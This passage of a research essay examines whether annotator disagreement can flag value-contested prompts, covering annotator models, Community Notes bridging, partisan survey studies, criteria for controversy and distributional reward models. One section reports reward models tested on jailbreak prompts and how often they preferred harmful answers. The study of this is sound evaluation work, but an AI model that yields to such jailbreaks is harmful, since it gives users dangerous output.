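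Its developers tested the model on simulated data with 150 annotators and 500 items, where they knew every annotator's true opinion. With five labels per item, the model's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average. The estimates from MACE, a similar model, averaged 0.58, because MACE assumes one true label per item and so rates reliable members of a minority as careless. The table shows how often the model recovered the minority group's opinion in another simulation, where the groups held different opinions on 20 percent of items and annotators spammed 10 percent of the time.

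| Labels per item | Minority is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Some of these results are worse than they look because the groups agreed on 80 percent of items, so a developer who assumed that the minority always shares the majority's opinion would be right about 80 percent of the time. When the minority makes up 10 percent of annotators, the model needs nine labels per item to be more accurate than that assumption. With five labels, about 59 percent of items have no minority annotator, and the model has to estimate the minority's opinion on those items from other items.

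When real disagreement was rare, the model also overestimated how often groups disagree. Most prompts in ordinary assistant data aren't contested, so using those estimates to flag prompts as contested would tend to produce false alarms.

On real data, the developers used NUTMEG to clean ratings of offensiveness and politeness, then trained classifiers to predict how each group's ratings would be distributed. For politeness, NUTMEG gave significantly better predictions than majority vote, MACE or the raw labels when they grouped annotators by age, education or gender, but not by race. None of the people in the test data were in the training data, so the improvement didn't come from recognizing individuals. For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than the others. The developers found many comments where opinion depends on personal taste, such as a compliment that contains a swear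 word, and others that could be sincere or sarcastic.

The offensiveness result points to a limitation of NUTMEG, which assumes one true label per group and so treats differences within a group as spam. If every age group splits 60 to 40 on whether it is wrong to eat meat, and annotators are grouped by age, NUTMEG would discard the minority view in every group. It can also use groups that other software infers from annotators' votes, which would suit this case better, but its developers haven't tested that.

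### Separating the item from the people

Backgrounds are unnecessary if annotators have judged one another's labels, as they did for VariErr, the sentence-inference dataset with a review round. Chew and colleagues used that round to estimate how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. They began by assuming one true label per item, namely the label whose written reasons received the most endorsements. Any other label counts as an error, and the probability p of an error follows

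log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + item_j + labeler_i + trial_t

Each term after the constant raises or lowers the odds of an error. The model estimates how widely each kind of term varies.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Error rate one deviation below average | Error rate one deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 9.5% | 31.6% |
| Labeler | 0.30 | 14.0% | 22.9% |
| Trial | 0.22 | 15.0% | 21.5% |

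Labels have an average error rate of 18 percent. The rate depends most on the item and less on the annotator.

The trial term is meant to capture momentary lapses, but the two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same labels. One rule counts any label that differs from the consensus as an error. The other also considers whether the labeler later endorsed the written reason. If the labeler rejected it, a consensus label counts as an error and a different label is excused. The figure of 0.22 therefore doesn't measure how much people vary from one day to the next.

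Chew and colleagues next looked for features of the text that predict errors. Sentence length and shared words had almost no effect, but ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error. This result partly follows from their definition of ambiguity, because they called an item ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one label valid. An item that all four people labeled the same way has no departures from the consensus and is unlikely to count as ambiguous. They acknowledge that their ambiguity measure comes from the annotations and treat it as a diagnostic, but they also conclude that ambiguity is the main source of item-level error.

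They then stopped assuming a single truth and counted a label as an error only if the labeler who gave it rejected the reason on review. The standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for labelers. Some labelers withdrew many more of their labels than others did, regardless of the item. These labelers may have been less careful the first time or stricter the second time, and neither would show a difference of perspective.

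Their test for one truth or several asks who endorses whose labels. The probability q that judge k accepts the label that labeler i gave to item j follows

log(q / (1 − q)) = constant + item_j + labeler_i + judge_k + pair_ik

Only the pair term can reveal camps, because it shows whether certain people accept each other's labels more than their general strictness would predict. According to Chew and colleagues, items should account for much more variance than anything else when a task has one truth, while labelers and pairs should account for much more than items when it has several.

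| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of the four variances |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 49% |
| Item | 0.97 | 40% |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.48 | 10% |
| Labeler | 0.13 | 1% |

They conclude that VariErr fits several truths better than one, but their results don't meet the condition they set, since items account for about four times as much variance as pairs. Most of the variation among people comes from judges, some of whom accepted nearly everything while others were stricter. A strict judge and a lenient one can still agree completely about what a sentence means. The pair figure is also hard to interpret because 4 of the 16 pairs are people judging their own reasons. If people tend to find their own reasoning convincing, that alone would produce differences between pairs.

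With only four annotators, all these estimates are rough. Chew and colleagues also warn that a strong pair effect wouldn't prove that several answers are valid, since two annotators may agree consistently because they learned the same shortcut or because only they are experts. The test still helps a project decide whether to merge its labels, but it gives only one result for a whole task, and a company deploying an assistant needs one for each prompt.

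### Separating quality from appeal to one side

Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, does produce an estimate for each item. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes. The program displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful, an approach called *bridging*. A helpful rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

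rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a general starting level, and i_u is the user's leniency. The numbers f_u and f_n are the user's and the note's positions on a line. Their product raises the prediction when user and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal to people regardless of side. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to be displayed, and a note at −0.08 or below is marked "not helpful".

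The software learns the positions from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. The larger penalty on i makes the model attribute ratings to viewpoint where possible.

As a worked example, suppose μ is 0.2, no user is especially lenient, left-leaning users have a position of 1 and right-leaning users −1.

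| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Helpful overall | i_n | f_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |
| B | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| C | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

For note A, the left's average of 0.9 gives 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9, and the right's average of 0.7 gives 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.7, so i_n is 0.60. Note B has the same share of helpful ratings, but the left's average is 1 and the right's is 0, so i_n is 0.30. With so many ratings, the penalties hardly change these values.

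The penalties decide the outcome for note C. Its ratings are 0.8 above the starting level, and both explanations, that the note is good or that it merely appeals to the left, fit them equally well. Because the penalty on i is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the solution with the smallest total penalty attributes five-sixths of the 0.8 to viewpoint. Equal penalties would have given an i_n of about 0.40 and put the note right at the threshold.

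If annotators replaced users and an assistant's answers replaced notes, an f_n far from zero could flag an answer that divides the camps. An answer with a low i_n and an f_n near zero would be unpopular with both. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses i_n and f_n similarly, to measure perceived helpfulness and polarization. The formula also seems to match X's practice closely, since the copy of the published algorithm in *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7 percent of the official note statuses.

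One weakness, which Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, is that the model gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones once it has accounted for ideology.

### True notes that nobody sees

Notes appear more often on inaccurate posts than on accurate ones. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 percent of those it judged accurate. Some notes on accurate posts were legitimate, since 37.4 percent of those notes addressed framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim. Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard, but its mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

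The program misses far more false claims than it catches. In October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that 93.1 percent of the false claims it had examined about the US midterm elections had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Perhaps nobody had written one. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate had earlier found that X never displayed 74 percent of the accurate notes users wrote about the 2024 US presidential election, according to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Some of those notes may have had too few ratings, but the rule also withholds any true note that one side rejects.

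Organized voting can have the same effect. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post that claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. A note refuting it earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked its Telegram subscribers, who numbered more than 160,000, to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other users might have voted the note down anyway.

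A single line may also be too simple to describe how people disagree. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each user and note a position on two lines. The first corresponds to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and news outlets, and adding it improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most.

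Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may really have been less helpful. The one-line model records such notes as slightly polarizing and not very good. A flag based on this model could similarly miss a contested answer, because an answer that divided annotators along a line the model left out could look mediocre.

### From camps back to single prompts

All these methods need people who have judged many of the same items. Andreou and Sirivianos's data average about 199 ratings per user and 91 per note. MultiPref's annotators each judged a similar number of preference pairs, but so few people judged each pair that two annotators chosen at random would have only about three in common. In HelpSteer2, which has a larger pool of annotators, they would usually have none. Models can link people indirectly, through others who overlap with both, but the camps they find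 are uncertain when these links are sparse. A project could fix this by having everyone judge the same hundred or so prompts before starting on the rest.

Knowing the camps would then make a small vote much more informative. In the earlier example, 10 percent of prompts were contested, annotators answered 80 percent of the factual ones correctly, and a prompt with a 3 to 2 vote had a 21 percent chance of being contested. Suppose the project team knows that three of the five annotators belong to one camp and two to the other, and that each votes with their camp on 90 percent of contested prompts.

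- A contested prompt splits the five exactly by camp with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 0.590.
- A factual prompt does so with probability 0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.026.

If the vote follows the camps, the chance that the prompt is contested is 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.023), or 72 percent. The rule still misses 41 percent of contested prompts, but it needs no extra votes on each prompt.

This calculation assumes that annotators make factual mistakes independently, but members of a camp can share mistakes. People who grew up in Nevada may agree about where Reno is, and disagree with everyone else, because they know the answer. Suppose another 5 percent of prompts are factual questions on which one camp holds a false belief as firmly as it holds its values. The 72 percent then falls to 54 percent. Adding annotators from the same camps wouldn't help distinguish these prompts from contested ones, since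 the votes would look the same on both. How much this matters depends on how often political and religious camps disagree about facts.

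## Surveys of disputed facts and shared values

Political camps disagree about facts often enough that a flag based on annotator disagreement can mark factual questions as contested. US unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, respondents said whether unemployment had gotten better, stayed the same or gotten worse over those years. More than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had gotten better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did, according to *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015).

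If three strong Democrats and two strong Republicans had voted on whether unemployment had improved, their votes would have split exactly by party about 22 percent of the time. In the earlier two-camp example, votes split by camp 2.6 percent of the time on an ordinary factual prompt and 59 percent of the time on a contested one. A flag for party-line votes would therefore mark the unemployment question more than eight times as often as an ordinary factual one, even though the government publishes the answer.

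The survey doesn't show what those Democrats believed. Some may have known that unemployment had fallen but not wanted to say so, and others may have guessed in their party's favor. Political scientists call answers that are more partisan than a person's underlying perceptions *expressive responding*. If most partisan disagreement about facts is expressive, a project could remove it by getting annotators to take accuracy seriously.

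### Paying people to be accurate

Prior and colleagues tested this in two national surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked for five facts, such as the unemployment rate and the share of people without health insurance. Some randomly chosen respondents earned $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. In 2008, another randomly chosen group got no money but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was "really important".

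George W. Bush was president at the time, so errors that made the economy look better than it was favored Republicans, and errors that made it look worse favored Democrats. Prior and colleagues measured partisan bias as the share of answers with errors that favored the respondent's own party minus the share with errors that favored the other party.

| | Errors favoring own party | Correct | Errors favoring other party | Partisan bias |
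|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys: no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Both surveys: payment | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008: no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008: request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| 2008: payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

Payment cut the bias by almost half, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. The 2008 results are even less certain, so this experiment is not enough to establish that a request without payment works as well as money.

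The request also barely changed the share of correct answers. It mainly replaced errors that favored the respondent's party with errors that favored the other party. If a similar request worked on annotators, their votes would split less along party lines, but they would be wrong about as often, and the question would look like one on which everyone guesses.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, found larger effects. In their first experiment, part of a 2008 election survey, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. In the second, with online workers in 2012, it reduced the gap by about 60 percent, and adding a smaller payment for answering "don't know" brought the reduction to about 80 percent. Many people had apparently been aware that they didn't know the answer and guessed in their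 party's favor. Forcing a choice between two answers encourages such guesses, which is a good reason to give annotators an "unsure" option, as Fleisig and colleagues recommend.

### How much of the gap is sincere

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Across 44 US studies, payments, requests for honesty and similar methods reduced the partisan gap by about a quarter on average. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which payment narrowed the gap only slightly and did not change which news sources people chose.

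The effect of accuracy incentives probably depends on the kind of fact. Someone who has heard the unemployment rate can report it when given a reason to, but a person who meets an unfamiliar claim has nothing to recall. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, predicted that unsure partisans would sincerely believe new claims that suited their side. In three experiments, 1,344 conservatives and liberals judged 20 politically sensitive statements, and partisan belief persisted despite incentives. This fits Prior and colleagues' finding that incentives made no difference among people who knew little about politics.

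Another problem is that people who are paid for correct answers can look them up. To try to avoid this, the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that without payment, Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats'. With a $2 reward, the gap was 0.38, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn the reward spent longer on the questions, so they were apparently trying to get them right.

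With a gap of 0.44 standard deviations, the two parties' answers still overlap heavily. If predictions follow a bell curve and are divided at the overall midpoint, about 59 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats would be on the optimistic side. Five annotators from the two parties would split exactly along party lines about 8 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if everyone answered by coin flip. Many partisan gaps about facts would therefore be hard to detect in a small vote. False alarms are a risk mainly on questions with much larger gaps, like the one about unemployment under Reagan.

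Incentives can't simply replace a flag, either. Prior and colleagues' request tells people that a question has a right answer, and a project team can say so only if it already knows the question is factual. The team could instead offer incentives on every prompt and check where the gap shrinks. A smaller gap would suggest that some annotators had been expressing loyalty or guessing. If the gap stayed the same, the cause could be a difference of values or a sincere false belief, and the team would still need a way to tell these apart.

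### An even split over vaccines

For example, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, reported in October that about half of parents mistakenly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. President Trump had recently issued an executive order calling for changes to childhood vaccination, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots given over several visits.

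Whether spacing out vaccines is healthier is a factual question. But if five randomly selected parents chose between an answer that says it is healthier and one that says it isn't, they would split 3 to 2 about 62 percent of the time, the same rate as for an evenly contested question. An assistant that followed the flag would tell parents that opinions differ. Parents' opinions do differ, but a parent who asks needs to know what the evidence shows.

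Data on annotators' politics might not help much here. KFF found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines across party lines, so the division over vaccine spacing may not be simply partisan.

Many mistaken views about vaccines are also loosely held. In an earlier poll, published in June, KFF (2026) asked about several vaccine myths and separated consistent believers and consistent deniers from a "mixed middle". KFF noted in July that more people expressed uncertainty about common myths than definitely believed them. A second round of votes would probably identify many people in the middle, but consistent believers would still look like a group with its own values.

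In KFF's June poll, people who often get health information from social media or AI were also generally more likely to believe the false claims. This doesn't show that AI caused the beliefs, since people without a trusted doctor were also more likely to hold them and may turn to other sources because they lack one. But it means an assistant's users may include many people who would stay misinformed after a vague answer.

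### Values that nearly everyone shares

Using disagreement to flag contested questions also assumes that questions people agree on are safe to treat as settled. Polls on interracial marriage show how badly this assumption can fail. Gallup found that approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 percent of Americans in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021.

In 1958, about 82 percent of random five-person panels of Americans would have included no one who approved. In 2021, all five members would have approved in about 73 percent of panels. The question is about values, but a disagreement flag would usually have missed it in both years. A reward model trained on the votes would have learned opposite answers in the two years, and the 1958 votes would have taught it a widespread prejudice with no warning that anything was wrong.

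Agreement can't distinguish a prejudice like this from a moral judgment an assistant can safely treat as settled, such as that torturing a child for amusement is wrong.

### Who is in the annotator pool

The sample of annotators is usually much narrower than a country's population. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the roughly 40 contractors whose judgments OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 90 percent had a university degree and about three-quarters were under 35.

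A narrow pool of annotators can make a contested question look settled. In the Malaysian survey on privileges for indigenous peoples, for example, five people drawn from all respondents would split 3 to 2 about 62 percent of the time. Five people drawn only from the Malay respondents, most of whom wanted to keep the privileges, would split that way only about 39 percent of the time.

A contested question can look more settled than a question of fact when annotators' views are more uniform than the public's. For example, the public might be evenly divided on whether it is wrong to eat meat, while 90 percent of a project's annotators take the same side.

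| Question and annotators | Chance of a 3 to 2 vote | Chance of a 5 to 0 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eating meat, annotators who match the public | 62% | 6% |
| Eating meat, annotators who lean 90 to 10 | 8% | 59% |
| Ordinary factual question, annotators right 80% of the time | 26% | 33% |

Adding annotators from the same pool makes this worse, because a larger panel matches the pool's 90 to 10 split more reliably. Statistical methods for finding groups of like-minded annotators also don't help if one group has few or no members in the pool.

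A trained model can become similarly one-sided. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that one OpenAI model trained with human feedback assigned more than 99 percent probability to approving of President Biden's performance, on which Americans were divided. They couldn't separate the annotators' influence from that of the other training data. Still, training that rewards one preferred answer would likely turn a modest majority into near certainty.

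Recruiting a more representative pool would reduce these misses, but it would also bring in more people who hold the public's false beliefs, which would produce more false alarms on questions like vaccine spacing.

### Asking people whether a question is factual

A project could ask annotators directly what kind of question they are answering, instead of inferring it from their votes. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to classify statements as factual (whether accurate or not) or as opinion. Only 26 percent classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35 percent did so for all five opinions. Someone guessing at random would get all five right in a given set about 3 percent of the time.

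Politics affected the answers. Eighty-nine percent of Democrats correctly classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63 percent of Republicans. People were generally more likely to call a statement factual if they agreed with it.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, asked 2,500 Americans to classify 12 statements as fact or opinion and found that 45.7 percent got no more than six right. If everyone had guessed, about 61 percent would have scored that low, so as a group the respondents did only a little better than chance. People with more education and political knowledge did better, while strong hostility toward the other party led to errors that favored one's own side.

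Some of this partisan bias goes away when people have another way to state their views. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, compare the problem to asking restaurant customers to rate excellent food after terrible service. Some will mark down the food because nobody has asked about the service. They ran four experiments in the United States and Israel with 10,614 respondents. Some respondents said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it as fact or opinion.

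The extra question narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, and the change was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had inflated the gap by 50 to 60 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Israel. By that estimate, the extra question removed a little more than a third of the US gap.

It didn't make people significantly more accurate. Some had known the right classification but given the wrong one to make a political point, and they improved. Others had given the right classification only because it suited their politics, and some of them got worse. The same happened when Prior and colleagues asked for accuracy, with the same consequence for a flag. An annotation project that asked "Do you agree?" before "Is this a matter of fact?" could expect less partisan labels, but not necessarily more accurate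 ones.

### Agreement makes morality look factual

Annotators who classify a question may also be reporting how much disagreement they expect. In *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008), the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley told people that somebody disagreed with one of their beliefs, then asked whether one of the two had to be mistaken. People treated moral beliefs as nearly as objective as factual ones and much more objective than matters of taste or social convention.

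The average hid large differences between moral beliefs. People thought there was a correct answer on whether it is wrong to open fire on a crowd, but they were much less likely to think so about abortion or assisted dying.

Goodwin and Darley's follow-up, *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* (2012), traced some of these differences to perceived consensus. The more agreement people thought a moral belief had, the more objective they considered it. People also saw judgments that an act is wrong as more objective than judgments that an act is good. Those who considered a belief objective were less open to someone who disagreed and judged that person more harshly.

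This is a problem for anyone testing a flag against human labels. When Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people which questions called for a value-based response, those people may have relied partly on how much agreement they expected. A flag based on disagreement would then match their labels fairly well even if disagreement were unrelated to whether a question depends on values. Moral claims that everyone accepts would be the hardest to find, because annotators wouldn't disagree about them and labelers wouldn't mark them as value-based.

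### When to teach an issue as controversial

Philosophers of education have debated a similar problem for decades. A teacher can present an answer as correct, or set out several views and leave the question open. To choose, the teacher needs a standard for what counts as controversial.

The *behavioral criterion* says that an issue is controversial if significant numbers of people disagree about it. The British philosopher Robert Dearden rejected this in *Controversial issues and the curriculum* (1981), because it would let any group, however ignorant, make a question controversial by denying the accepted answer. If enough people insisted that the earth is flat, teachers would have to present its shape as an open question.

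Dearden proposed what philosophers now call the *epistemic criterion*, which counts an issue as controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. He used "reason" to mean the knowledge and standards of evidence available at the time, so an issue can become settled as knowledge grows. His criterion covers questions where the evidence is insufficient, such as whether anything lives under the ice of Europa. It also covers questions where people agree about what matters but weigh it differently, or disagree about what matters.

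Michael Hand defended the criterion in *What should we teach as controversial?* (2008). He argued that education should above all equip students to think and act rationally, which means believing things because the evidence and arguments support them. A teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads students about how strong the arguments are. Hand applied this to morality as well as science. A year earlier, he had argued that the usual moral objections to homosexuality fail, so schools should teach that it is morally acceptable, even though many people disagreed.

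That conclusion illustrates critics' concern that somebody has to decide which views are contrary to reason, and reasonable people may disagree about that too. Trevor Cooling (2012), in *What is a controversial issue?*, objected that the criterion gives too little weight to the diversity of beliefs in society, including religious ones. Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The controversy over controversies*, argued for more flexibility and recommended "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher gives a view and the reasons for it but leaves students room to reach another conclusion.

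Experts can also be confidently wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a teacher who deferred to it in 1970 would have presented a prejudice as knowledge. An advantage of the behavioral criterion is that an authority can't declare a dispute closed while many people still object. This matters more for an AI company than for a teacher, because one decision by the company about what counts as settled can affect the answers that millions of people read.

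The epistemic criterion is also hard to apply to moral questions. A strict reading would leave few of them open, because a philosopher who thinks the argument against eating meat succeeds could call it settled whether eating meat is wrong. But almost any moral view has some argument behind it, so nearly all moral questions would stay open under a lenient reading.

### A flag applies the behavioral criterion

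A disagreement flag counts how many annotators disagree, regardless of whether they have good reasons, so it applies the behavioral criterion. But it is meant to find contested questions, which are defined by something close to the epistemic criterion. The two criteria give different results in two of the four cases below.

| | Annotators disagree | Annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| Informed people can reasonably differ | Whether it is wrong to eat meat, with a mixed pool | Whether it is wrong to eat meat, with a pool of vegetarians |
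| One answer is contrary to reason | Whether spacing out vaccines is healthier | Whether torturing a child for amusement is acceptable |

Everything in the left column is controversial under the behavioral criterion, and everything in the top row is controversial under the epistemic criterion. Judged against the epistemic criterion, the behavioral one therefore gives a false positive on the vaccine question and a false negative on the vegetarians' vote.

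Better votes would narrow the difference between the criteria. A project could recruit annotators on both sides of common disputes, give them the relevant evidence, and encourage accuracy. It could also ask them for reasons and have other annotators judge whether those reasons make sense. But someone would have to decide which evidence is relevant and which reasons make sense, and the behavioral criterion was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

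### Evolution beside affirmative action

Researchers have already built datasets of "controversial" questions using a criterion similar to the behavioral one. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, which pairs yes-or-no questions with web pages that give opposite answers. Disagreement between web pages, like disagreement between annotators, is weak evidence of which answers are reasonable.

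*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) lists 18 of the questions. One is "Is Evolution a proven theory?", and others are whether affirmative action is reverse discrimination and whether Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" is obscene. Only the affirmative action and "Howl" questions clearly depend on moral or political values. Some have factual answers, such as whether gonorrhea spreads only through sex (it doesn't, because a mother can pass it to her baby during birth). Several depend on a definition, such as whether Botox is a type of plastic surgery, and one is whether Comic Sans is unprofessional.

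People disagree on the evolution question for several reasons. Some answer no because they reject evolution on religious grounds. Others accept evolution but object to the word "proven", since scientists support theories with evidence rather than proving them the way mathematicians prove theorems. A good answer would clear up the wording and say that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming. Presenting the two sides as equally supported would mislead the user.

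The wording of a survey question can greatly change how divided people seem about evolution. In 2019, the Pew Research Center asked some Americans whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, and asked about God's role only in a follow-up question. In this group, 31 percent said humans had always existed in their present form. Another group chose between evolution guided by God, evolution without God and no evolution in a single question, and only 18 percent said humans had not evolved. Some people in the first group had apparently rejected evolution to affirm a belief in God.

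If a panel of five were asked whether humans evolved, that change would reduce the chance of a 3 to 2 vote from about 46 percent to 22 percent. Whether the question was flagged could therefore depend on whether the answer options let religious annotators accept evolution without seeming to deny God.

Triedman and Shmatikov tried to limit their benchmark to matters of opinion. They took 107 issues from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, and asked AI models to choose a side on each. But the issues include climate change, which ProCon has framed as the factual question of whether human activity is primarily responsible.

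The models' answers don't separate facts from values either. All five models that answered the full set took the same side on climate change every time, and all agreed every time that a vegetarian diet is beneficial. They favored medical aid in dying in 98.9 percent of responses. If those models replaced human annotators, a disagreement flag would mark all three questions as settled. The prompts demanded a choice between two positions, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well discuss these issues more evenly in ordinary conversation.

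## Using disagreement to change training and answers

A flag is useful only if it changes what an assistant learns or how it answers. The most direct change is to the reward model. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, which can show that one answer is slightly better than another, but not that some people love an answer and others hate it.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from well-off families and vote against answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant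 out. Most users then have a little less to read, but the students who need the grant don't hear about it from the chatbot.

Their method gives each answer a bell curve of scores with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another becomes

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As before, engineers choose the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two separate peaks.

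The model can learn an answer's spread (σ) even if each pair has only one vote, because it compares results across many pairs. Suppose a divisive answer (σ = 2) and an ordinary one (σ = 0.5) both beat a mediocre rival 60 percent of the time. Against a second rival two points worse than the first, the ordinary answer wins 99.9 percent of the time and the divisive one only 89 percent, because some people prefer almost any other answer to the divisive one.

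Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. The reward model's training data didn't label which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards. But those standards came from the raters' instructions rather than their own values, and a large σ doesn't show which of these caused it. It could also come from careless choices, which count as hidden context too.

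The spread of scores can also change training. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 percent of the prompts. The two new models preferred it for 30.5 and 32.1 percent when answers were judged by their average scores, and for 20.3 and 13.4 percent when each answer was judged by the score at the bottom 1 percent of its distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about two points below the standard model's.

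This cautious scoring would favor a balanced answer about eating meat. Suppose an answer that condemns it has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 2, while a balanced answer that covers the main positions has a mean of 0 and a σ of 0.5. The bottom 1 percent of a bell curve lies at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the condemnation scores −4.2 and the balanced answer −1.2. Training would therefore favor the balanced answer, even though its mean is lower.

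The same numbers could come from ratings of two answers about whether spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. A clear "no" would please some parents and annoy others, while a vague answer would annoy hardly anyone. Cautious scoring would then train the assistant to be vague about a matter of fact.

### Detecting divided pairs

Standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators are divided over which is better as when they agree. In *Diverging Preferences*, one such model's scores for the two answers in a HelpSteer2 pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the winner and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

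The same study built two models that predict a spread. The first also uses a mean and a standard deviation, but it learns from how strongly people voted. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores stands for a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference and more than 1.5 for a strong one. Training then matches the predicted shares of these votes to the real ones. The model expects a pair to divide people if

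|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

is low, which happens when the spreads are large compared with the gap between the means. The weight λ comes from trying out values on separate data.

The second model predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5 to an answer, then multiplies the share of 1s by the share of 5s. The product is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts that half the annotators will give a 1 and half a 5.

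The researchers measured detection by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
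| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and spread | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| New mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
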